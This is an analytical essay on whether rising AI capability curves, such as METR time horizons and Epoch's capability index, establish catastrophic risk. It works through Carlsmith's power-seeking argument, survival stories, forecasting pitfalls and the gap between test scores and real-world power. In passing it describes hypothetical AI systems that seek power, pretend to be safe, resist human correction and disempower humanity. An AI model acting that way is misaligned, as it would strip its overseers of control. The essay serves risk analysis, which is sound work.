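# Why rising AI capability curves do not by themselves establish danger

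## What the curves measure and what the warning claims

An AI capability curve plots some measure of progress in artificial intelligence against time. Most track large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents that companies build on them, which operate a computer to carry out whole tasks. Nearly all the curves rise, some exponentially. Some researchers and commentators warn that such AI, once advanced enough, could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and they often open their case with a chart. For example, a dashboard of AI risks on the website Globaia begins with a section called "The Acceleration", which gives growth rates for compute and task length and a history of test scores.

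A chart of this sort shows how systems have scored or the resources used to build them. The warning is also about what the systems will try to do, what they will be in a position to do, and whether anyone could stop them. Arguing from the chart to the warning therefore requires further premises, which depend partly on what the chart measures.

### Four kinds of curve

The simplest curve plots training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The axis is usually logarithmic, so each gridline marks ten times more compute than the last. Globaia reports that training compute grows fivefold a year. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart of the research institute Epoch AI report that the AI chip capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. But compute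 is an input, and a poor guide to capability across years because software also improves. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software lets developers reach the same capability with about six times less compute each year.

A second sort of chart tracks results on a single benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The axis normally shows the percentage a model gets right. Scale AI, a company, recently developed a benchmark called DualChem in partnership with a US government centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad ends. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the best models answer about 67 per cent correctly. Since a percentage can't exceed 100, every such curve must eventually flatten, even if the models keep improving.

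Composite indices are meant to avoid that ceiling. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models and has no meaning outside the scale. Bogaart and colleagues report a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the record in November 2026. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature. Fable 5.2 is above the trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is "just one data point".

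A single index score also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the older Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The scores are uncertain as well. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) describes a new method for comparing models directly, which gives only a 72 per cent probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

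The most famous chart of all plots the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled people to carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the time a task takes a person, the fitted probability that the model succeeds is

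p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)),

where a and b are numbers that the fit supplies. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p(t) equals one half. That happens when a = b log t, so the horizon is e^(a/b). The axis thus counts human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it is a measure of how hard a task is, and the agents themselves usually finish several times faster than people do.

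The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. The safest current estimate for the strongest models is therefore somewhere above 16 hours on well-specified software tasks.

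METR has since moved to longer and more open-ended work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential improvement in some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that require judgement.

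The slope of this chart is more robust than the points on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Equal distances on the axis are also not equally hard to cover. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

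Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, generalises the complaint. He argues that no measure of AI capability has an interval scale like a thermometer's, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. Scores can rank models fairly well without showing how much better one is than another. A curve that OpenAI published in November 2026 lends his view some support. It tracks log-perplexity, roughly how badly a model predicts unseen text, before any later training. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, score almost the same on it. On Epoch AI's index, they are 27 points apart.

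### The warning

The warning is that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. A recent example came in response to METR's study of AI development inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the study's central estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, may be less than a year away. He writes that if it comes that quickly, it is "likely to cause everyone to die", though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that people could stop the laboratories.

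In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes a less bloody version, in which humanity loses control over its future during 2027. He calls that unlikely but realistic. Whatever their merits, these forecasts do not follow from an estimate of 1.9.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* finds that people who post the time-horizon chart usually claim that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. That would be a very large change, but predicting it requires different premises from predicting human extinction.

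### Ability, inclination and opportunity

Suppose a town has a locksmith who can open any door. That is her capability. Her propensity is how often she does a given thing when she is able to, such as letting herself into other people's houses. Opportunity is the rest of the situation, such as the owners being away, the street being dark and the house having no alarm. A burglary requires all three. A chart of the locks she has mastered could have climbed for years while burglaries stayed at zero. If she did start burgling houses, and nobody could arrest her or fit a lock that kept her out, the town would have lost control of her.

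The terms carry over to AI with little change. A system's capability is what it can do when someone directs it to a task and gives it suitable tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) likewise treats capability evaluations as tests of what systems can and cannot do, and it includes tools, settings and computing budget among the conditions that a tester should specify. Propensity is how often a system behaves in a certain way when it is able to. Opportunity covers the access, permissions and lack of safeguards that would let a harmful attempt succeed. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop systems that act against their intentions.

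One of Epoch AI's experiments shows how wide the gap can be between a measured capability and actual danger. Its researchers had GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that it produced working attacks on all six, for about $1,000 each and without human input. This is a striking capability, but the researchers had asked for the attacks, so the result doesn't show whether the model would mount one unprompted. They also worked offline, so the model had no access to Firefox users, though someone else who downloaded it could provide that access.

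DualChem produced findings about both capability and propensity from one set of questions. The 67 per cent figure measures capability. FedScoop also reports that models answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous, which is a propensity that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

Developers and researchers already assess capability and danger separately. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the record-setting Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic still rated its misalignment risk "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. That rating is open to doubt, but nobody could have inferred it from the ECI. After an international meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out research priorities that include assessing both the capabilities and the propensities that would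 let AI systems undermine human control.

### From the curve to the catastrophe

With these terms in hand, the route from a rising line to the end of human control breaks into five claims.

1. The trend continues, and systems go on to score much higher than they do now.
2. Scores become power in the world. A system that does well on tests can also get things done among people, companies and computers, some of which resist it.
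3. Systems have harmful aims. (Where a person misuses the system, the harmful aims are that person's.)
4. Safeguards fail, so that monitoring, restricted access and shutdown do not prevent or halt the attempt.
5. The harm is catastrophic, meaning mass death or lasting disempowerment, as opposed to an expensive incident from which people recover.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has divided the argument in a similar way and put a probability on each premise.

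A capability curve bears directly on only one of the warning's claims, that the trend will continue, and even for that claim it supplies only past data. Evidence about what drives the trend helps with extrapolation, which is why METR's study of Anthropic drew so much attention. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, which would suggest a self-reinforcing process. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez cautions that the speed-up applies to easily measured kinds of task, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed much of the reasoning about its cause from the public version.

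We have to look at work outside the test suite to see how scores translate into power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at the company completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. That is fast progress, but it is still far from a 50 per cent success rate on 16-hour tasks. The comparison is only rough, because the tasks and the ways of judging success differ.

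The capability axis does not directly measure aims, safeguards or the scale of the harm. Two systems with the same score could pursue quite different aims, and one company could supervise a system closely while another gives the same system free access to the internet. Higher capability may well make harmful aims more likely or safeguards weaker, but that is a separate empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

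### Two readings of "does not establish"

People who say that a capability curve does not establish danger may mean that it does not entail danger, or that it is no evidence of danger. One statement entails another when the first cannot be true while the second is false. A rising curve does not entail catastrophe, because it could keep rising in a world where systems do only what their users intend, or where the safeguards hold. The thesis that capability curves do not by themselves establish danger requires only that they do not entail it.

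Evidence is a weaker relation. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was, and it can do so without coming anywhere near proof. It does not follow from the failure of entailment that the curve is no evidence, and for the catastrophe in the warning there is a simple argument that capability, at least, is evidence. Call the catastrophe H and the capability it requires C. Since H cannot happen without C, the probability of "H and C" is just the probability of H, and so

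P(H | C) = P(H) / P(C).

If a catastrophe is possible and requires a capability that may not exist, learning that the capability exists makes the catastrophe more likely. The increase is larger the more doubtful the capability was. Someone who gave catastrophe a 2 per cent chance and the capability a 50 per cent chance should move to 4 per cent on learning that the capability exists. Someone who was already 95 per cent sure of the capability should move from 2 per cent to about 2.1. Mowshowitz reacted to METR's findings in roughly this way, making only minor changes to his views on the grounds that he had already made the major ones.

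The argument is weaker when applied to the curve, because scores are an imperfect sign of the capability that a catastrophe would need. The advances that raise the scores could also give defenders better tools, which would be evidence against danger. It is therefore open to dispute whether a given curve is, on balance, evidence for or against danger, and how strong that evidence is. The answer depends on how capability relates to aims and safeguards, and observing that the curve falls short of proof does not settle it.

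## The argument for catastrophe in steps, and how far a curve moves it

Anyone who puts a probability on each step between AI progress and catastrophe can work out how much a rising capability curve adds to the risk. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He stresses that his numbers are guesses, but they show where a capability curve affects the argument and how much of the argument depends on other evidence.

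### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith examines one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems with aims that nobody intended gain power over people and keep it. He expects such systems to seek power because it helps with most aims. Unlike a melted reactor, they would try to stop people from cleaning up the damage.

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people. The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith gives each a probability on the assumption that those above it are true. The short names for the premises are added here.

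| Name | Premise | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| Difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
| Damage | Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
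| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity. | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment drastically reduces the value of humanity's future. | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent.

Carlsmith bases the 65 per cent for Feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress. He doesn't defend that forecast in the report, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. His doubt about Incentives is mainly that collections of specialised systems might do most of the work, with no need for a single system that plans and understands power.

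He finds Difficulty the hardest to judge. Developers select systems for behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives that produce it. But selecting hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent the problem, and he regards a system that successfully pretends to be safe as a fairly specific possibility. On Damage, he expects smaller accidents to come first, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake, but he doubts that all of them will be careful enough. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far short of the end of human control, so he thinks it slightly more likely than not that people would stop the process before it got there.

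Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to rely on the overall probability. It ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

### Putting a curve into the sum

Suppose the capability curves go on rising until nobody doubts that APS systems are feasible. This is already generous to the curves, because Feasibility covers strategic awareness as well as skill. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches Carlsmith's premises to its own list of claims, has a separate entry for systems' awareness of their own situation. A score in mathematics is not much of a guide to that. But grant the whole premise, and replace 65 per cent with 100:

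1 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079.

If Feasibility were certain, Carlsmith's figures would put the risk at about 8 per cent instead of 5. This follows from the rule P(H | C) = P(H) / P(C). Dividing by 0.65, his probability for Feasibility, multiplies the risk by about 1.5, whatever the other five numbers are.

Now suppose that someone also argues that more capable systems would be harder to contain, and doubles Disempowerment from 40 per cent to 80. The product rises to about 16 per cent, three times its original value, and most of the increase comes from the second change. A chart of scores can't justify that change, which requires an argument that the systems doing the damage would gain more from progress than the people, institutions and other AI systems trying to stop them. Such an argument might be right, but superior intelligence doesn't always bring control. Carlsmith points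 out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

His revision shows the same limit. If Feasibility were certain and the other five numbers stayed the same, the product would be just under 8 per cent. Adding the point or two he allows for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises still leaves it below 10. His revised estimate is above 10, so he must have become more worried about something besides Feasibility, although the update gives no new figures for the separate premises.

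Some versions of the argument have no premise about how capable AI will become. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the case in three conditionals. If people build superhuman AI systems, those systems will probably be goal-directed. If they are goal-directed, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. A capability curve could give us reason to expect superhuman systems without making any of the three conditionals more credible.

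### Why the odds can stay where they were

The same point holds in terms of evidence. Take two hypotheses about a world in which APS systems are feasible. On D, for dangerous, they lead to catastrophe. On B, for benign, they don't, whether because they behave well, because people stop them or because nobody bothers to build them. Bayes' rule gives the effect of an observation E, here the curve, on the odds between the two:

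P(D | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | D) / P(E | B)] × [P(D) / P(B)].

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the curve would be if D were true with how probable it would be if B were. If the curve is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. With Carlsmith's numbers, the whole distribution looks like this:

| Outcome by 2070 | Before | With Feasibility certain |
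|---|---|---|
| APS systems are not feasible | 35% | 0% |
| Feasible, no catastrophe | 59.9% | 92.1% |
| Feasible, catastrophe | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Odds of catastrophe, if feasible | 1 to 12 | 1 to 12 |

Ruling out the first row frees 35 percentage points, of which 32 go to the benign outcome and 3 to catastrophe. Someone who learns only that powerful AI is coming should therefore become more confident of a catastrophe and much more confident of powerful AI that doesn't cause one.

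Anyone who takes the curve as a warning has to explain why it would be more probable in dangerous worlds than in benign ones. If a steep curve were twice as probable in dangerous worlds, the odds would rise to about 1 to 6 and the risk to about 15 per cent. But a smooth, closely watched curve might be more probable in benign worlds, which would put the likelihood ratio below 1. When capability rises fairly gradually, as Carlsmith says, people see failures while they are still small enough to correct, and then change products, laws and habits.

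### Timing and stakes

The best reason to think steep curves are a bad sign is that they may leave less time to prepare. Carlsmith's last five probabilities already assume that APS systems become feasible by 2070, so learning that they will is no reason to change any of the five. Learning that they will arrive in 2030 rather than 2065 could be. His 40 per cent for Difficulty rests partly on the thought that 50 years is a long time to improve methods for controlling what systems want, which is less reassuring if a curve shows that most of those years won't be available.

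Fast progress also makes correction harder once systems are in use. Carlsmith gives three reasons:

- The world has less time to learn from failures and respond to them.
- There is more general upheaval.
- A lead of a few months becomes a bigger advantage, for anyone who has it, when capability is growing quickly. That could be a careless company or a misaligned system.

All of this would raise Damage and Disempowerment, and the argument does start from the slope of a curve. But it also relies on an assumption about how fast researchers and governments can react, which the slope doesn't measure. An early arrival would help forecasters in one way. The dangerous systems would be more like today's, so experiments on present models would be better evidence about them, whether the results were good or bad.

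A capability curve can make the other steps in the argument matter more even if it doesn't change their probabilities. For example, a safety technique might halve the probability of Difficulty from 40 per cent to 20. If APS systems had only a 10 per cent chance of being feasible, the technique would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points. At Carlsmith's 65 per cent it would cut the risk by 2.6 points, and at certainty by 4. Someone whose estimate of feasibility rose from 10 per cent to certainty after seeing the charts could therefore conclude that finding out what AI systems will aim at had become ten times more important, even if they had learned nothing about those aims.

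### Four ways to survive

Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) examines how humanity could survive. Its argument for catastrophe has only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways for each to fail.

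1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
4. Oversight: some of them do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Each story has its own difficulty. Cappelen and colleagues argue against a technical plateau by citing recent progress and the money and talent behind it. They add that superhuman intelligence may not be necessary, since millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons could be dangerous enough. A ban would need worldwide agreement, while every country would have a reason to cheat. Alignment is difficult because resources are scarce and we plan to control the machines, both of which put their goals in conflict with ours.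 Oversight would have to become more reliable as systems became more powerful, and even if safety usually kept ahead of danger, the lapses would add up over a long enough period.

The paper compares the four stories to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the probability of destruction is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. The paper calculates this using the estimates of several imaginary people. The table below adds a last column showing what would happen to each person's result if a capability curve completely ruled out a technical plateau.

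| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction | Destruction without a technical plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 24% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

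The strong optimist's risk estimate rises tenfold, but only to one in a thousand. The highest estimates barely change, because the people who gave them never expected the technology to stall. Nearly all the disagreement in the table remains after everyone takes the curve into account.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and they set aside worries about scarce training data or weak planning as more relevant to the next few decades. On that timescale, a seven-year chart provides little evidence about a permanent plateau, whether the curve rises or flattens.

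Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". If you think there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the plateaus saves us, then to keep the risk below 5 per cent you would have to give alignment and oversight together more than a 75 per cent chance of working when the plateaus fail. They call that quite a strong attitude. Whether it is too strong depends on how good their objections to alignment and oversight are, not on the capability curve.

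Vredenburgh, replying to the paper, doubts that even a true technical plateau would end the danger, because some risks build up gradually. Before a financial crisis, for example, banks become more fragile and more entangled for years without visible trouble. AI systems whose capabilities had stopped growing could weaken institutions in the same way simply by being in wide use. Cappelen and colleagues respond that this wouldn't count as a technical plateau on their definition, since the systems would have been powerful enough to destroy us. That preserves their taxonomy, but it means that no one could recognise a technical plateau from a flat capability curve.

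### The trouble with multiplying

The most common complaint about Carlsmith's method is that multiplying a long chain of probabilities gives too low a result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes his argument that people who are unwilling to assign very high probabilities can make anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80 per cent will get at most 26 per cent after six stages and 11 per cent after ten.

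Carlsmith raised this problem himself. As a check, he compressed his argument into three premises: that APS systems are feasible (65 per cent), that safe ones are much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones (35 per cent), and that the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20 per cent). This also comes to about 5 per cent. He admits the check is weak, because by then he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. His better reply, which he also makes in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, is that some events require many steps, and treating such an event as a single claim can hide how many things have to be true at once.

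The survival stories can be manipulated in the same way, although Cappelen and colleagues use them to argue that the risk is high. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that the stories omit futures with many superhuman systems, in which the aligned ones might restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add this as a fifth story. But if the moderate optimist also gives it an even chance, the risk halves to about 3 per cent.

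Counting routes to disaster instead of steps produces the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how someone can list many ways an event could happen, slightly overestimate the probability of each and add them up. Ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each make disaster about 65 per cent likely, whereas adding the chances gives 100 per cent. The probability is lower still if some of the ten are the same route under different names.

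A related objection is that the steps in Carlsmith's argument are not independent. Strictly speaking, he never assumes that they are. The rule

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

holds however closely the events are connected. The danger is that people think they are estimating P(C | A and B) when they are really estimating something closer to P(C). In a passage reproduced in *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky suspects the forecaster Nate Silver of having done this with Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver was probably imagining the later contests with the Trump he already believed in, and not with one who had just won all the earlier ones.

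The error can be large. If three steps each have a 50 per cent chance and are treated as unrelated, the probability of all three is 12.5 per cent. But suppose that half of possible worlds are careless, with a 90 per cent chance of each step, and half are careful, with a 10 per cent chance of each. Each step still has a 50 per cent chance overall, yet the probability of all three is 36.5 per cent. This is because once the first step has happened, we are probably in a careless world, where the second and third are much more likely. A similar dependence could well hold among Carlsmith's later premises, because a world that has let AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage is probably not good at stopping them.

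Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that averages can make the risk look too high, because when the steps are very uncertain, a few high-risk possibilities raise the average. He estimates the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, and thinks it more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent. If each of the three steps above were equally likely to have a 10 or a 90 per cent chance, independently of the others, the average risk would be 12.5 per cent, although in half the cases it would be under 1 per cent. But someone deciding how much to spend on precautions doesn't know which case they are in, and an insurer in that position would charge for the average risk.

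Dung suggests treating the two methods as bounds on the probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, because catastrophe could happen without all his premises being true, and the survival stories give an upper bound, because we could survive in a way that nobody has listed. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. Such a list is never complete, but it's usually good enough because we have seen many people miss parties. We have no similar experience of civilisations surviving superhuman AI.

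The bounds are also less tight than they look, because the two figures cover different things. Carlsmith's 5 per cent is for misaligned power-seeking up to 2070, while the moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent covers thousands of years and includes destruction by terrorists using AI. Both bounds are also guesses, since they are calculated from guesses.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (reissued in 2026 with a new preface), argues that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic that an estimate is right. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but human extinction through AI has no close precedent. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people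 will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to deduce the probability from a trusted theory. Physics and the record of past impacts make that possible for asteroids, but nothing comparable exists for AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that putting a number on it makes it look more rigorous than it is.

They object to using forecasts to justify laws that place real burdens on people, such as limits on releasing AI models for anyone to download, but not to forecasting in general or to academic work on this question. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's estimate of 10 per cent isn't such a reason.

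The defenders of these estimates concede a good deal of this. Carlsmith says that his numbers should be "held very lightly", and offers them because a phrase like "significant risk" conveys even less about what he thinks. Cappelen and colleagues liken their method to Fermi estimation, which breaks an unknown quantity into parts that are easier to guess. But their own table supports the critics. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's (the paper mistakenly says this of survival), only because the pessimist gives each layer a 10 per cent chance of holding and the optimist gives it 90. A method that allows answers from 0.01 to 66 per cent is useful for locating a disagreement, but a minister can't use it to decide which answer to act on.

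It is hard to judge the risk without numbers, though. One alternative is the precautionary principle, which roughly says to avoid choices with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh observes that its verdict depends on how many choices you consider at once. Each slightly more capable system adds very little risk, so the principle permits it, but the whole series might add enough risk to be forbidden. Nor does the unreliability of the estimates show that the risk is low, since an estimate of 0.01 per cent is no easier to justify than one of 10 per cent.

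Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does not change the limit on how far a capability curve can raise the estimated risk. Someone who rejects every probability in Carlsmith's table except the 65 per cent for Feasibility can still calculate that becoming certain of Feasibility would multiply their estimate by about 1.5, whatever it was. But they could not get the initial estimate from the curves.

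## From a test score to power in the world

To cause a trillion dollars of damage or the lasting disempowerment of humanity, an AI system would have to do something in the real world like what it does in tests, and overcome people who could refuse, resist or switch it off. A good test score is some evidence of the system's ability, but much weaker evidence of its power, which also depends on what everyone else does.

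### What a 50 per cent success rate allows us to conclude

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the time-horizon paper, published a note for METR about conclusions that people were drawing from the paper without enough evidence. A model with a 50% time horizon of several hours fails half its attempts at tasks of that length, and Kwa points out that some work isn't worth automating unless at least 98% of attempts succeed. People were therefore too quick to conclude that they could hand such a model any shorter task. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over. The model may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

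A model's time horizon is shorter when the required success rate is higher. Ho (2025) notes in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that the best model in METR's original paper had a horizon of about an hour at 50 per cent reliability but only about 15 minutes at 80 per cent. Going from 50 to 80 per cent raises the odds of success fourfold, and the horizon fell fourfold. If the same rule held for a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, its horizon would be about 4 hours at 80 per cent and about 10 minutes at 99 per cent.

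| Success rate | Odds of success | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | about 20 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 10 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and Kwa says that nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks. If mistakes in the test made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. People aren't perfectly reliable either. Ho reports that METR's paid testers succeeded on only about half of the hour-long tasks, although some failed because they were bored or because the pay scheme rewarded giving up early.

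A long time horizon is good evidence that a model can sometimes do a difficult task, but not that it can do so reliably. How much this distinction matters for danger depends on the consequences of failure for whoever is making the attempt.

### Coffee, chess and hacking

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's follow-up research found that horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models interpret images poorly. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. Ho describes a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, who found that a chart based on chess would have given early 1990s computers horizons of hours or days, but those computers could not do a day's work at anything else.

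A gap of this kind may only be a delay. In a comment on Ho's essay, Kwa predicted that tasks closer to economic value would be harder for AI by a constant factor, but that AI would improve at them at similar rates. If the horizon for computer use doubled every seven months, it would reach the present horizon for software in about three years if the gap is 40-fold, and in about four years if it is 100-fold. But Kwa has found that the rate of improvement varies a lot between domains, so the real delay could be much shorter or longer.

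The gap between test scores and power in the world may be small for some dangers, such as hacking, which is close to the kind of work that METR measures. Doubting that AI could run a factory is not a reason to dismiss its ability to break into the factory's computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has its own set of hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that the horizon on these tasks, at 80 per cent reliability, doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more.

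### Messy tasks

Even within software, test tasks differ from most work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a model can attempt them without already knowing a company's code. Ho illustrates why this matters with his own email. Language models have long been able to write a plausible email in seconds, but to answer his they would need to know what he said in earlier conversations, what he thinks of a colleague's project and which opportunities he wants. METR's original paper scored its tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors, including whether the environment changes during the work and whether a computer alone can score the result.

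Kwa gives a reason to expect test scores to overstate what the models can do. Developers train them by trial and error on large numbers of tasks that a computer can grade, and any test that a computer can grade resembles that training. To avoid overestimating how well models do real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies build for themselves, which he says is hard. Very long horizons are also hard to interpret, because most human projects that last for months involve working with other people, and METR's tasks include no exchanges with a person. It is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that a system could do a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

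An attempt to take power from people would be about as messy as a task can be. No one would have specified what counts as success, the situation would keep changing, and people would be trying to stop it. Scores on well-specified tasks show that a system has some of the skills it would need, such as writing code or finding security flaws, but not that it can combine them while people are resisting it.

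### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a system with the necessary abilities doesn't automatically have power, meaning the ability to change its environment. Many of the limits on that power, they argue, lie outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model that becomes twice as good at mathematics doesn't gain a bank account, a security clearance or a hospital's trust as a result.

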